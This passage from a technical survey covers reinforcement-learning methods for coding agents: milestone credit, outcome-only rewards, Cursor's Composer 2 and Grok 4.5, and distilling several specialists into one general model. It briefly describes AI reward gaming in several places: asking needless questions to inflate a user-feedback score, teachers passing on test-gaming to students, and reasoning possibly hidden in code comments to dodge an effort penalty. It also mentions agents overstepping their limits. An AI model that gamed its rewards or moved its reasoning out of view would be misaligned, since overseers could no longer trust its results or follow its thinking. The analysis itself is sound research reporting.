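The first-attempt score is the fairest comparison with other systems, because the model sees output from the benchmark's hidden tests before its second attempt. Part of FC-SWE's 2.8-point gain over GRPO on this score may come from extra practice, since FC-SWE can use up to twice as many attempts per training step. A version that allowed second attempts but didn't show the model the earlier failure scored 40.4 percent, about halfway between GRPO and the full method. Liufu and colleagues trained each version once, so differences this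 small may not recur if the training is repeated.

### Giving credit for milestones

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify useful steps within an attempt. The training software has a list of the relevant files, usually those the human patch changed, and of the tests that should pass. A step earns credit for finding or reading a relevant file or for fixing a fail-to-pass test, and loses credit for breaking a pass-to-pass test.

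Suppose the hotel bug involves one relevant file, two fail-to-pass tests and 50 pass-to-pass tests. With the weights that Cui and colleagues chose, the steps of one attempt would earn:

| Step | Credit |
|---|---|
| A search lists billing.py | +0.01 |
| The agent reads billing.py | +0.04 |
| An edit fixes the bill for the January guest | +0.10 |
| Another edit breaks one older test | −0.022 |
| The agent repairs it | +0.022 |
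| Subtracting full dates fixes two-month stays | +0.10 |

Reading the file again receives no credit, and breaking a test to repair it later receives almost none. Each step also receives a small share of later steps' credit, because a good edit often depends on an earlier search. The software adds each step's total credit to the ordinary advantage. If the attempt fails with an advantage of −0.25, the edit that fixed the January bill has about −0.15, so the update discourages that edit less than the rest of the attempt.

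To measure this progress, a second sandbox repeats every edit and runs the hidden tests while the agent keeps working in the first. This added about two seconds to an average attempt, in which the model spent 327 seconds generating text.

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with milestone credit, which raised its score from 53.6 to 63.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 30.8 to 39.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. Training with GRPO reached 58.2 and 33.9 percent. Removing the milestones and leaving the rest of the method unchanged lowered the scores to 59.4 and 34.7 percent, which is the most direct evidence that milestones help. The model with milestone credit also needed fewer turns on Verified, averaging 82 compared with 116 without it.

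Milestones would help less with the currency task. The agent may read all the right files and still draw the wrong conclusion at call 12, and if no test result changes then, it loses no credit for the mistake. The method can also give too little credit to a correct solution that uses different files from the human's. Cui and colleagues also discard groups in which every attempt fails, while SPROUT and FC-SWE get a training signal from them.

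### The case for rewarding only the outcome

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that rewarding only the outcome can be enough, even over long sessions. They think earlier training of this kind stalled because developers gave the model too few attempts at hard tasks and let it drift during training.

A group of attempts at a task is informative if it contains both a success and a failure. If the model solves the task with a small probability p, a developer who wants a share τ of groups to be informative needs about ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p) attempts per group. With p = 0.05 and τ = 0.8, that is 32 attempts. With eight attempts, only 34 percent of groups would be informative.

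To limit drift, Pu and colleagues use each batch of attempts for a single update and penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. They tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate everyday applications such as shopping and email. They trained Qwen3-14B on 90 tasks, with 32 attempts at each. Its average score on the standard test rose from 32.4 to 83.2 percent under the same limits on turns and context.

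They then changed one part of the recipe at a time:

| Change | Effect on the AppWorld score |
|---|---|
| Use each batch for two updates | −17.4 points |
| Make 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| Remove the penalty for moving away from the starting model | −7.0 |
| Drop the hardest tasks | −6.0 |
| Reward the share of tests passed | −1.8 |

Partial credit made the result slightly worse. The number of attempts and the handling of updates had much larger effects, but each figure comes from one training run, and the version with eight attempts received only a quarter as much training.

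Pu and colleagues also applied the approach to bug fixing, with the same Qwen3.5-9B model that Cui and colleagues used. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison of the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| | Cui and colleagues | Pu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 53.6% | 31.3% |
| Score after training | 63.8% | 47.9% |
| Turn limit | 200 | 80 |
| Token limit | 256,000 | 36,000 |
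| Tools | Search, read, edit, shell and submit | Shell only |
| Attempts per task | 16 | 16 |
| Reward | Final tests and milestones | Final tests, with −0.2 if there is no patch to test |

Pu and colleagues gained more points, 16.6 against 10.2, but they started from a much lower score. Their test of partial credit doesn't settle the question of milestones either, because they based the reward on the share of tests that passed at the end and gave every step in an attempt the same advantage, whereas SWE-MILE's credit differs from step to step.

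A decisive comparison would test the recipe of Pu and colleagues with and without milestone credit, keeping the model, tools, tasks, limits and total computing budget the same. It would repeat each version several times and vary both the number of attempts and the length of the tasks. If the benefit of milestones vanished with enough attempts, milestones would mainly have been making up for too little exploration. If the benefit remained and grew with the length of the session, sharing credit among the steps would be a separate problem that takes a lot of computing to solve with more attempts.

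So far, training on the outcome alone seems sufficient for large gains in sessions of up to about 80 turns, but these experiments don't show that it is the most efficient signal for sessions of 300. Given the results of Pu and colleagues, new methods should have to beat a carefully run outcome-only baseline. SPROUT's comparison doesn't clearly meet that standard, because GRPO lowered two of the three scores.

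### When the model changes during an attempt

Long attempts also create a scheduling problem. Suppose three attempts in a group finish in ten minutes and the fourth takes two hours. If the developer waits for the fourth before updating the model, most of the hardware may sit idle. Compaction makes this worse because some attempts need several extra generations.

Many developers therefore use asynchronous training, in which some machines keep generating rollouts while others update the model. A rollout may start with version 100 of the model and end after the training machines have reached version 104. The policy gradient assumes that rollouts come from the model being updated, but these come from an older one.

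A common correction uses the ratio of the probabilities that the current and old models give a token. If the old model gave it a probability of 0.20 and the current one gives it 0.30, the ratio is 1.5. The algorithm multiplies the advantage by this ratio, so tokens that the current model would choose more often count for more. It also limits the ratio's effect on an update. With the settings of Cui and colleagues, a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once the ratio passes 1.28. The limit keeps updates stable but discards some useful information from old attempts.

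Cursor tries to keep the difference between the model generating rollouts and the model being trained small. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the machines that generate rollouts can load new weights in the middle of an attempt, so one rollout can contain tokens from several versions of the model, with later tokens coming from newer versions. Li and colleagues avoid waiting for a group of attempts to finish by making only one attempt per task and using PPO's extra model, which must also be trained, to estimate the expected score.

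Even identical weights can give different probabilities during generation and training, because the generation software is built for speed and does its arithmetic differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few parts of the network, a small rounding difference can change which parts process the token. Cursor and Cognition have both addressed this by recording which parts were used during the attempt and using the same ones in training. Pan and colleagues still describe the mismatch between generation and training as one of the most serious problems in their asynchronous training.

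Pu and colleagues measured a drop of 17.4 points from using a batch for just one extra update. They could avoid stale attempts, meaning those made by an earlier version of the model, because their sessions were short enough to wait for. When attempts last hours, a developer has to either leave machines idle or train on stale ones.

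## Cursor's Composer 2: an open general model retrained inside a product, March 2026

Cursor had to solve most of these problems at once to train Composer 2. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how it did so, and is the fullest public account of a company turning a general model into a coding specialist for its own customers. OpenAI had disclosed much less about its Codex models, and academic teams had published complete training recipes mostly for smaller models that were not part of a product.

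Cursor was less open at first. When it released the first Composer in October 2025, Willison (2025) noticed that it didn't say whether it had trained the model from scratch. When asked whether Composer was built on an open model, the Cursor researcher Sasha Rush replied only that the company's main focus was RL. Cursor said the next version, Composer 1.5, used more than 20 times as much RL. Composer 2, which started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, added continued pretraining. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that two committees of the US House of Representatives later found that the starting model became public only after an outside developer identified it.

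### Why Cursor chose Kimi K2.5

Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor used three of its own tests to compare it with two other open Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.

One test, FreshBench, consists of factual questions about programming. Cursor built it from moments when earlier Composer models had to read a library's source code or search the web to finish a task, so it concentrates on what those models didn't know. In another test, the model must write out the text of a file after a long series of edits, and its answer is compared with the correct text character by character. The last test measures how well the model predicts Cursor's private code by adding up the loss for each token, which is higher when the model gave the correct token a lower probability. For example, the loss is about 0.22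 for a probability of 0.8 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5.

| Model | FreshBench (higher is better) | Error in tracking edits (lower is better) | Loss on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

Kimi K2.5 came first only on FreshBench, and DeepSeek V3.2 won the other two tests. Cursor says it chose Kimi for its generally strong results and for practical reasons, such as how efficiently it ran on Cursor's systems. Cursor seems to have used the tests mainly to confirm that a candidate was good enough. They don't rank finished agents. GPT-5.4 beats Composer 2 on Cursor's own benchmark, yet it had a larger error in tracking edits (103) than any of the three open models.

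Cursor deliberately ignored the candidates' scores on coding-agent benchmarks. It found that these scores predict little about the final model, because RL can drastically change a model's skill at long tasks.

### More text prediction before RL

Golubev and colleagues had taken a general model straight into SFT and RL. Cursor put a stage of continued pretraining in front, so the whole recipe had four steps:

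1. Text prediction on a large collection consisting mostly of code, in sequences of 32,000 tokens. This took most of the computing power used before RL.
2. A shorter period of the same training with sequences of 256,000 tokens, so that the model could work with long sessions.
3. A short round of SFT on selected coding tasks.
4. RL in simulated Cursor sessions.

The first step is needed because RL can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally. A model that has never seen a library in training will rarely use it correctly, however many attempts it makes.

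To test whether better prediction leads to better RL results, Cursor ran a smaller experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open coding model from Alibaba. It made three versions with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, gave each the same kind of brief SFT, and then ran identical RL on all three. Versions with lower loss before RL earned higher reward after a fixed number of RL steps.

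This supports the order of the stages, but the evidence is thin. Cursor compared only three versions of one model, and it measured reward after a fixed number of steps, so the other versions might have caught up with longer training. Cursor also didn't test whether using the same computing power for extra RL would have helped more. Nor does the result imply that, among different models, the one with the lowest loss is the best to start from. Cursor chose a different model even though DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest loss.

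During continued pretraining, Cursor also added layers that predict several tokens ahead. The main model can check a batch of predicted tokens faster than it can generate them one by one, so users get answers sooner.

### Training in the harness that users have

In the RL stage, Cursor mainly tried to make training as much like real use as possible. OpenAI's Codex models had already shown that a model works best with the tools it trained on. If a model learns to edit files by giving line numbers, but the product's editing tool expects the old text and its replacement, the model has to work in an unfamiliar way and some of what it learned no longer helps.

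Cursor trained Composer 2 with the tools of the Cursor harness. Some of these tools can't run inside an isolated environment. Semantic search, for example, which finds code by meaning instead of by matching words, depends on Cursor's servers. Cursor therefore ran a shadow copy of those servers for training, which answered the model's tool calls as the real ones would answer a customer's. It tested the model the same way during training, on a fixed version of the product.

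The environments ran on Anyrun, which Cursor also uses for customers' cloud agents. Each environment is a separate virtual machine with a full set of development software, including a browser. One cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of them and start more than 500 per second. Anyrun can save a machine's memory and disk during an attempt, so a hardware failure doesn't lose hours of work. A separate service checks all traffic to the internet and blocks what Cursor doesn't allow, which limits the harm an overstepping agent could do. Programs inside the machine need no special settings for this, so the environment stays realistic.

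Cursor also drew its RL tasks from a mix of common requests to match real use. Besides changing files, people ask Cursor to answer questions, write plans, fix version control problems and watch long-running jobs. It never trained on the same task twice. Later in training, it picked hard tasks more often, judging difficulty by simple signs such as how many turns and how much reasoning a task took.

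Cursor deliberately made training differ from the product in a few ways. It checked the details of tool calls more strictly to make the model more precise, and it removed some tools from some environments to make the model easier to steer.

Training also had to use the same arithmetic as generation. Cursor stored many numbers in a four-bit format to generate attempts quickly, and the training software used the same format to recalculate the model's probabilities. When Cursor's engineers used a fast approximation for division in this format, training broke down after roughly a hundred RL steps.

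### Keeping small differences small

Composer 2 learns from groups of attempts, as in GRPO, with some changes. The main one is that Cursor doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. If it did, two passing attempts scoring 1.00 and 0.99 would get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as one pass and one complete failure.

This problem rarely comes up with a pass-or-fail reward, because all passing attempts get the same score. Cursor's reward also covers style, communication and effort, so almost every group where all attempts pass will contain small differences in score.

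Cursor dropped a second division for a similar reason. The original GRPO divides each token's contribution to the update by the length of the attempt. If two failed attempts both have an advantage of −0.25, but one is 1,000 tokens long and the other is 10,000, each token in the longer one is penalized a tenth as much. Training therefore does less to discourage long, rambling failures.

Like Pu and colleagues, Cursor also penalised the model for drifting away from a reference version of itself. Training software can estimate this drift from r, the probability the reference gives a token divided by the probability the current model gives it. Many open programs use the formula r − 1 − ln r, while Cursor uses −ln r. Both have the same average, and the first varies less as long as the two models are similar. But if the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it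 0.005, r is 100, so the first formula yields about 94.4 and Cursor's about −4.6. Once the models have drifted apart, a few such tokens can dominate the first formula's estimate.

### Rewards for style, and habits that no test catches

Cursor wanted Composer 2 to be pleasant to work with as well as capable, so it added rewards for style and communication and penalties for nuisances such as unfinished to-do lists. Cursor doesn't describe how it graded style, so others can't copy this part of the training.

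Cursor could not write all these rewards in advance because some habits, such as reasoning in code comments and using no tool except the terminal, appeared only during RL.

Both habits make sense for a model trained to raise its score. A model can read, search and edit files through a terminal, so it can pass most tests without any other tool, although it then gives up aids such as semantic search. The comments may have come from Cursor's penalty on effort, which included thinking. If a token of private reasoning added more to the penalty than a token inside an edit, moving the reasoning into comments would have lowered the penalty. This is only a guess, because Cursor publishes neither the penalty's weights nor a cause for the comments.

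### A price on effort that falls as the work gets longer

Users dislike waiting for a simple answer, but they also don't want an agent to rush a difficult repair. Cursor subtracts a penalty from the reward that takes account of both:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x measures the effort in an attempt as a weighted sum of the number of tool calls, the number of turns, and the tokens used for thinking, tool calls, tool results and the final message. The constants k and q set how sharply the curve bends. At q = 0 it would be a straight line, so each unit of effort would add the same penalty.

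Cursor doesn't give its values, but k = 1 and q = 0.5 show the effect. The formula then becomes 2(√(1 + x) − 1):

| Effort x | Penalty C(x) | Cost of each unit since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.29 |

The first three units of effort cost as much as the last seven.

Only differences in penalty between attempts at the same task affect training, because subtracting the group's mean removes any penalty they share. On an easy task, an attempt with an effort of 8 loses 2 points more than one with an effort of 3. On a long task, an attempt with an effort of 108 loses only about 0.48 points more than one with 103, although the gap is also five units. In practice, Cursor would scale these numbers to fit the rest of the reward. Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward brevity on easy tasks, but only weakly when every attempt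 takes hundreds of steps.

Under the penalty that Golubev and colleagues used, a success is worth nothing once the agent reaches a turn limit, but Cursor's curve has no such limit built in. Cursor reports that the model also learned some efficient habits from the penalties, such as making several tool calls at once. For the hotel bug, the agent could open billing.py, its tests and the invoice template in one turn instead of three.

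### What CursorBench measures

Cursor wrote its own benchmark to evaluate Composer 2 because, it argues, public benchmarks correlate only loosely with how useful a model is in practice. SWE-bench consists mostly of isolated bug fixes, and many Terminal-Bench tasks are closer to puzzles than to ordinary engineering. Public tasks also come from open repositories, so their solutions end up in training data. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after it found evidence that leading models could reproduce the human-written patches from memory.

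CursorBench's tasks come from real sessions of Cursor's engineers. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual, though its requests are much shorter than theirs. Cursor regularly replaces the tasks with harder ones, and solutions in the third version change more than twice as many lines and files as those in the first.

One task shows how little information the agent gets. An engineer complains that a program reports failure after three tries, although the second and third succeeded, and asks the agent to check the code and the server logs. The code looks correct, and the logs contain only unrelated warnings. An agent that reads only the file it was shown will miss the cause, which is a fault in the build tool that translates the program into an older form of JavaScript. In the translated version, the error from the first try is never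 cleared, so the program raises it again at the end.

Cursor also grades code quality, efficiency and behaviour, and it has smaller tests for particular problems. One checks whether the model leaves the code alone when a user only asks a question. Another interrupts the model partway through a task to see how it handles new instructions.

### How much the training gained

In Cursor's harness, Composer 2 beat its starting model on all three of the main benchmarks:

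| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 47.3% | 65.1% |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% | 47.9% | 65.9% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 58.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 59.1% | 64.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 66.5% | 76.8% |

(The Terminal-Bench score for Claude comes from the public leaderboard, where it ran in Claude Code.)

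Composer 2 scored 25.3 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, 14.4 higher on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. But Moonshot reported 73.0 percent for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual in its own set-up, only 0.7 points below Composer 2, and Cursor calls the two models similar on this benchmark. Most of the Terminal-Bench gain remains when Composer 2 is compared with the 50.8 percent Moonshot reported.

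So the training helped most on the kind of work it was designed for and, by the stricter comparison, hardly helped on well-described bug fixes. Some of the gain in Cursor's harness must come from the model's familiarity with that harness. This benefits Cursor customers, who will use the model there, but it is little evidence of how Composer 2 would do elsewhere. RL raised both the average score and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

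The large gain on CursorBench calls for some caution. Cursor wrote the tasks and keeps them private, and Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor used the benchmark throughout training to guide the model's development. Even if no task leaked into the training data, choosing training methods by their CursorBench scores will favour Composer over models whose makers have never seen the test. The gain on Terminal-Bench, which Cursor didn't write, is better evidence that the model improved.

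The case for Composer 2 rested on price as much as accuracy. On CursorBench, it scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and slightly above Claude Opus 4.6, but a typical task cost about as much as it would with a small model or a large model set to low effort. A company that needs a model only for programming can give up other abilities to get this accuracy at a lower price.

Cursor did not publish a version of Composer 2 trained without continued pretraining or one trained in a different harness. The scores therefore show that the whole recipe worked, but not how much each part contributed.

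### Learning from live users

Cursor could train on the reactions of people using its product, a source of practice most developers lack. This training on live feedback runs in cycles as short as five hours. The short cycles also limit the problem of stale attempts, because users are reacting to a model only slightly older than the one being updated.

The method doesn't compare several attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, because a real hotel owner asks once and sees one answer. If the owner undoes the edit, the cause might be a bad edit, a change of plan or a misunderstanding. The training software therefore has to find the pattern across many unrelated requests, which fits Cursor's finding that the signal needs very large batches.

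The measured gains were small, with edits surviving in the codebase 2.28 percent more often. If 80 percent of edits had survived before, about 82 percent would survive after the change, and detecting that difference reliably would take several thousand edits from each version. This result can't be compared with the 25 points on CursorBench, which came from a different kind of training and a different measure.

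A model can also game a reward based on user reactions. It can raise the share of its edits that survive by making only safe edits, or by asking a question whenever an edit looks risky. Some of those questions would be welcome, since coding agents often overstep. But a reward that counts only the edits the model makes doesn't separate sensible questions from those asked only to protect the score, so live feedback needs the same kind of monitoring as the simulated sessions.

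### Composer 2.5 and the general model that followed

Composer 2.5 was again a coding specialist built on an open model. On a newer version of the benchmark, CursorBench 3.1, Cursor lists it close to the best settings of two much more expensive rivals:

| Model and effort setting | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 64.8% | $11.02 |
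| GPT-5.5, extra high | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 62.6% | $3.59 |

GPT-5.5 at its highest listed setting scored 1.1 points more than Composer 2.5, at about eight times the cost. Fable 5 scored clearly higher, at 33 times the cost. Composer 2.5's 63.2 percent can't be compared with Composer 2's earlier 61.3 percent because the benchmark had changed. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits training the model inside its harness, which combines the strengths of both. That is plausible, but the table doesn't separate this effect from that of the rest of the training.

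Cursor's later training also supplemented a single score with written feedback used as coaching, according to ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* (2026). Unlike the final test result of a long session, a comment can point to the step that went wrong.

In April 2026, Cursor began a partnership with SpaceX that gave it access to far more computing power. In June, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*, Cursor announced that it was training a model from scratch rather than starting from an existing one. The model was to be about as large as the leading Claude and GPT models, use ten to twenty times the computing power of earlier Cursor models, and handle more than code.

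The model almost certainly became Grok 4.5, released on 8 July with SpaceXAI, the AI company led by Elon Musk. The timing and description fit, though Cursor doesn't say outright that they are the same model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it the first model the company built for more than software engineering. Its training data included trillions of tokens recording how people and agents work in Cursor, along with research papers and tasks from science and office work. RL covered programming and other professional work. Even so, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that its makers pitched it more as a tool for coding and agentic work than as a consumer chatbot.

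Existing RL tasks had become too easy, so for Grok 4.5 Cursor needed tasks that even the best models failed. Its engineers specified a problem and a way to check the answer, and large groups of agents then built, tested and refined the RL environment. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

Grok 4.5 also exposed a weakness in CursorBench, which is that a private benchmark is more likely to leak into its owner's training data than into other companies'. An earlier copy of Cursor's codebase accidentally went into Grok 4.5's training, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on the benchmark. Cursor had previously argued that tasks from its private sessions could not leak into training data. It left the CursorBench score out of the announcement and removed the data for future models.

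SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) presented Grok 4.6, released the same week, as an early result of their work together. The future of the Composer line is less certain. In July, Cursor promised to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release more models of its size. The model menu on Cursor's later home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, lists Grok but not Composer, though this is weak evidence that Cursor has dropped the line.

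The choice of starting model has also become political. In November, the two House committees reported that Cursor's developer planned to explore phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk", but had made no decision and set no timetable. If it phases them out, any new Composer will need to start from another open model of similar quality or a smaller one that the developer trains itself. On 30 November, Cursor took the name Grok Build. The product kept its agent harness, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

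## Merging coding specialists back into general models, from March 2026

OpenAI had already given up its separate coding line by the time Cursor began building a general model. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 for ChatGPT, Codex and outside developers, calling it the company's first mainline reasoning model with the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.5 followed on 23 April, and Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, confirmed that there would be no GPT-5.5-Codex. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that since GPT-5.4 "there's no separate coding line anymore". OpenAI had also shut down its original Codex model in 2023 in favour of general models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*.

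OpenAI says it merged its coding and general models "to simplify the choice between models when using Codex" and because coding, office work and computer use matter most when combined on long tasks. An agent that adds foreign currencies to the hotel program may also have to read the accountant's spreadsheet, try the booking page in a browser and write instructions for the staff. With separate models, the user has to choose one that is weaker at part of the job.

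OpenAI doesn't say how it gave GPT-5.4 the specialist's abilities. It may have trained the new model in the same coding environments, had it learn from GPT-5.3-Codex, or both. Its own tests show little sign of a loss in programming:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 55.6% | 56.8% | 57.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.2% | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop) | 47.3% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
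| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 65.8% | 77.3% | 82.7% |
| GDPval (office work) | 70.9% | 70.9% | 83.0% |

OpenAI first published a desktop score of 64.7 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. A new setting that keeps screenshots at their original resolution raised it to 74.0 percent, so GPT-5.4 improved on the specialist's desktop score by one point rather than ten, and its big gain was in office work.

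*Composer 2 Technical Report* gives results for both models in Cursor's harness, where GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.3-Codex on all three main benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored 66.5 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex 64.8, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher in OpenAI's results. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 12.5 points lower in Cursor's run than in OpenAI's, and GPT-5.4 scored 8.6 points lower. The specialist's larger drop would make sense if it depended more on the tools it was trained with. But the two models were only about two points apart in each run, and OpenAI's safety filters disturbed Cursor's run. The filters refused five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Cursor scored each refusal as a failure. GPT-5.4's clearest lead, 63.9 to 59.1 percent, is on CursorBench, where requests are short and vague. It was also the newer model, so its lead can't all be credited to merging.

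The merger also brought the coding specialist's cybersecurity risks into the main product. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* reports that GPT-5.4 was the first general reasoning model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity capability, a rating GPT-5.3-Codex already had.

GPT-5.5, a general model, also outscored the last coding specialist, GPT-5.3-Codex, on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports a score of 82.7 percent, 5.4 points more than GPT-5.3-Codex scored eleven weeks earlier. On an internal test of long coding tasks, which OpenAI estimates would take a person a median of 20 hours, GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5 percent.

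### Learning from several specialists at once

Many developers of open models still train specialists, but only as a step towards a general model. They start from one shared model and train several copies separately, each with its own tasks and rewards. They then train another copy, the student, to combine what the specialists learned. (Developers often call these specialists "experts", which has nothing to do with the experts inside a mixture-of-experts model.)

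Training the specialists separately lets each one use a reward suited to its task. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, states that the training signals for different kinds of programming often conflict. Tests can check whether a bug is fixed, but not whether a web page is "cool and street-style", which is one of the requests the model has to handle.

The usual way to combine the specialists is on-policy distillation with several teachers:

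1. The student attempts a task, using tools as it would in RL.
2. The training software picks the specialist for that kind of task.
3. The specialist reads the student's rollout and gives its own probability for each token the student wrote. It doesn't attempt the task itself.
4. The software compares the two models' probabilities and updates the student.

If p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's, the signal for that token is

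log(q/p)

This number replaces the advantage in the policy gradient. Suppose the test of a two-month hotel stay has just failed, and the student begins another edit with a token to which it gave a probability of 0.2. If the teacher gives that token 0.6, the signal is log(0.6/0.2) = +1.10, and the update makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is log(0.05/0.2) = −1.39, and the update makes it less likely. The signal is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

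The training pulls the student towards the teacher overall. Suppose the student edits again with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.8, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The signals are +1.10 for editing and −0.69 for stopping, and their average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is 0.2 × 1.10 − 0.8 × 0.69 = −0.33. This average is never above zero, and it equals zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Its negative is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

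GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, while this method gives each token its own. If the student misreads a comment at the 12th of 300 tool calls, the teacher can score that conclusion low and the sensible work around it high. The method doesn't need a successful attempt or a group of rollouts to compare. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists with only one rollout per prompt.

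But the signal measures agreement with the teacher, and the teacher can be wrong. If a coding specialist has learned to game tests, its student may learn to do the same, even though the student was never graded on tests. *Motif 3* leaves test results out of the merging stage. Kuaishou kept them, training KAT-Coder-V2 on both the teachers' signals and an ordinary RL reward. The reward partly counteracts a teacher's signal when following that teacher leads to failure.

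Developers also differ in how much of the teacher's output they use. The simplest version compares the teacher's and student's probabilities only for the token the student chose. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes comparing them for every possible next token, which is more informative but makes running the teachers take more compute.

### How four developers divide the work

Moonshot built Kimi K3 from nine specialist models, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort, which Kimi's launch announcement calls low, high and max. Because the specialists differ in effort level, K3 learns from them how much to think as well as what to do.

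Even after merging, K3 isn't easy to use with other models on the same job. Moonshot trained it with all of its earlier reasoning kept in the context, and warns that its output can become very unstable if a harness drops that reasoning or a user switches to K3 in the middle of another model's session.

KAT-Coder-V2 combines five specialist models, for repository work, web pages, the command line, web search and general tasks. Each went through SFT and RL before the merger. The merged model scored 79.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, just below the 80.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.6. The KAT-Coder-V2 report calls the merging "lossless" in its introduction, but later says that it "inevitably incurs a slight performance degradation" compared with the separate specialists. The later account is more believable, since one set of weights has to hold what five sets held before.

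*IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a model with four specialists: one for working smoothly with users, one for long coding and security tasks, one for general agent work, and one for operating across the harnesses Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. The last specialist addresses difficulty with unfamiliar tools, a weakness that also affected OpenAI's coding models, which worked best with OpenAI's own tools. On one long task, a version of IQuest-Q1 made 35 faulty tool calls because the tools had unfamiliar names and parameters. An agent built on the model traced the problem through 6,054 tool calls and found that most of the training data used a single format. People reviewed its diagnosis before approving a new training run with more varied formats.

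During RL for IQuest-Q1, all attempts in a group use the same harness and version, so the scores don't mix a model's skill with the quality of its tools. In the merging stage, the signal log(q/p) is limited to a fixed range. Without this limit, a token with p = 0.2 and q = 0.0001 would get a signal of −7.6 and could outweigh many ordinary tokens.

IQuest-Q1 scored 57.5 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 59.4 for GLM-5.3-Flash, another open model, and 79.2 for Claude Opus 5. The IQuest-Q1 results don't include scores for the four specialists, so they don't show how much performance was lost in the merging.

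Labs have no agreed way to divide skills among specialists. Reflection's Beam, an open model from November 2026, has just two. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the first learned software engineering, mathematics, web search and office work together, and the second was for alignment. Reflection evidently thought one specialist could learn programming along with most other skilled work.

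### How merging can favour some skills over others

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) claims that a merged student matched or beat its strongest teacher in most domains. A smaller open experiment shows how easily the method can fall short of that. Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, gave a 3-billion-parameter model SFT on a mixture of mathematics, code and instruction following, and then used RL to make a specialist in each. Finally, they merged the three with plain on-policy distillation and with a corrected version:

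| Skill | Before RL | Specialist | Plain merging | Corrected merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 18.0 | 24.2 | 21.3 | 22.4 |
| Code | 17.6 | 21.7 | 19.3 | 21.7 |
| Instruction following | 41.5 | 51.1 | 43.6 | 49.6 |
| Share of the specialists' total gain | 0% | 100% | 35.6% | 83.4% |

Plain merging recovered about half of the specialist's gain in mathematics, but less than a quarter in instruction following. To test whether the teachers contradicted each other, Gao and colleagues had all three score every token. The highest and lowest probabilities differed by more than a factor of about 2.7 on only 0.62 percent of tokens, and removing the tokens on which the teachers disagreed most made the student worse.

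The main cause was answer length. Instruction-following tasks made up 20.3 percent of the prompts, but their answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for mathematics and code. Because every token counted equally, instruction following supplied only 0.99 percent of the tokens used to compute the updates.

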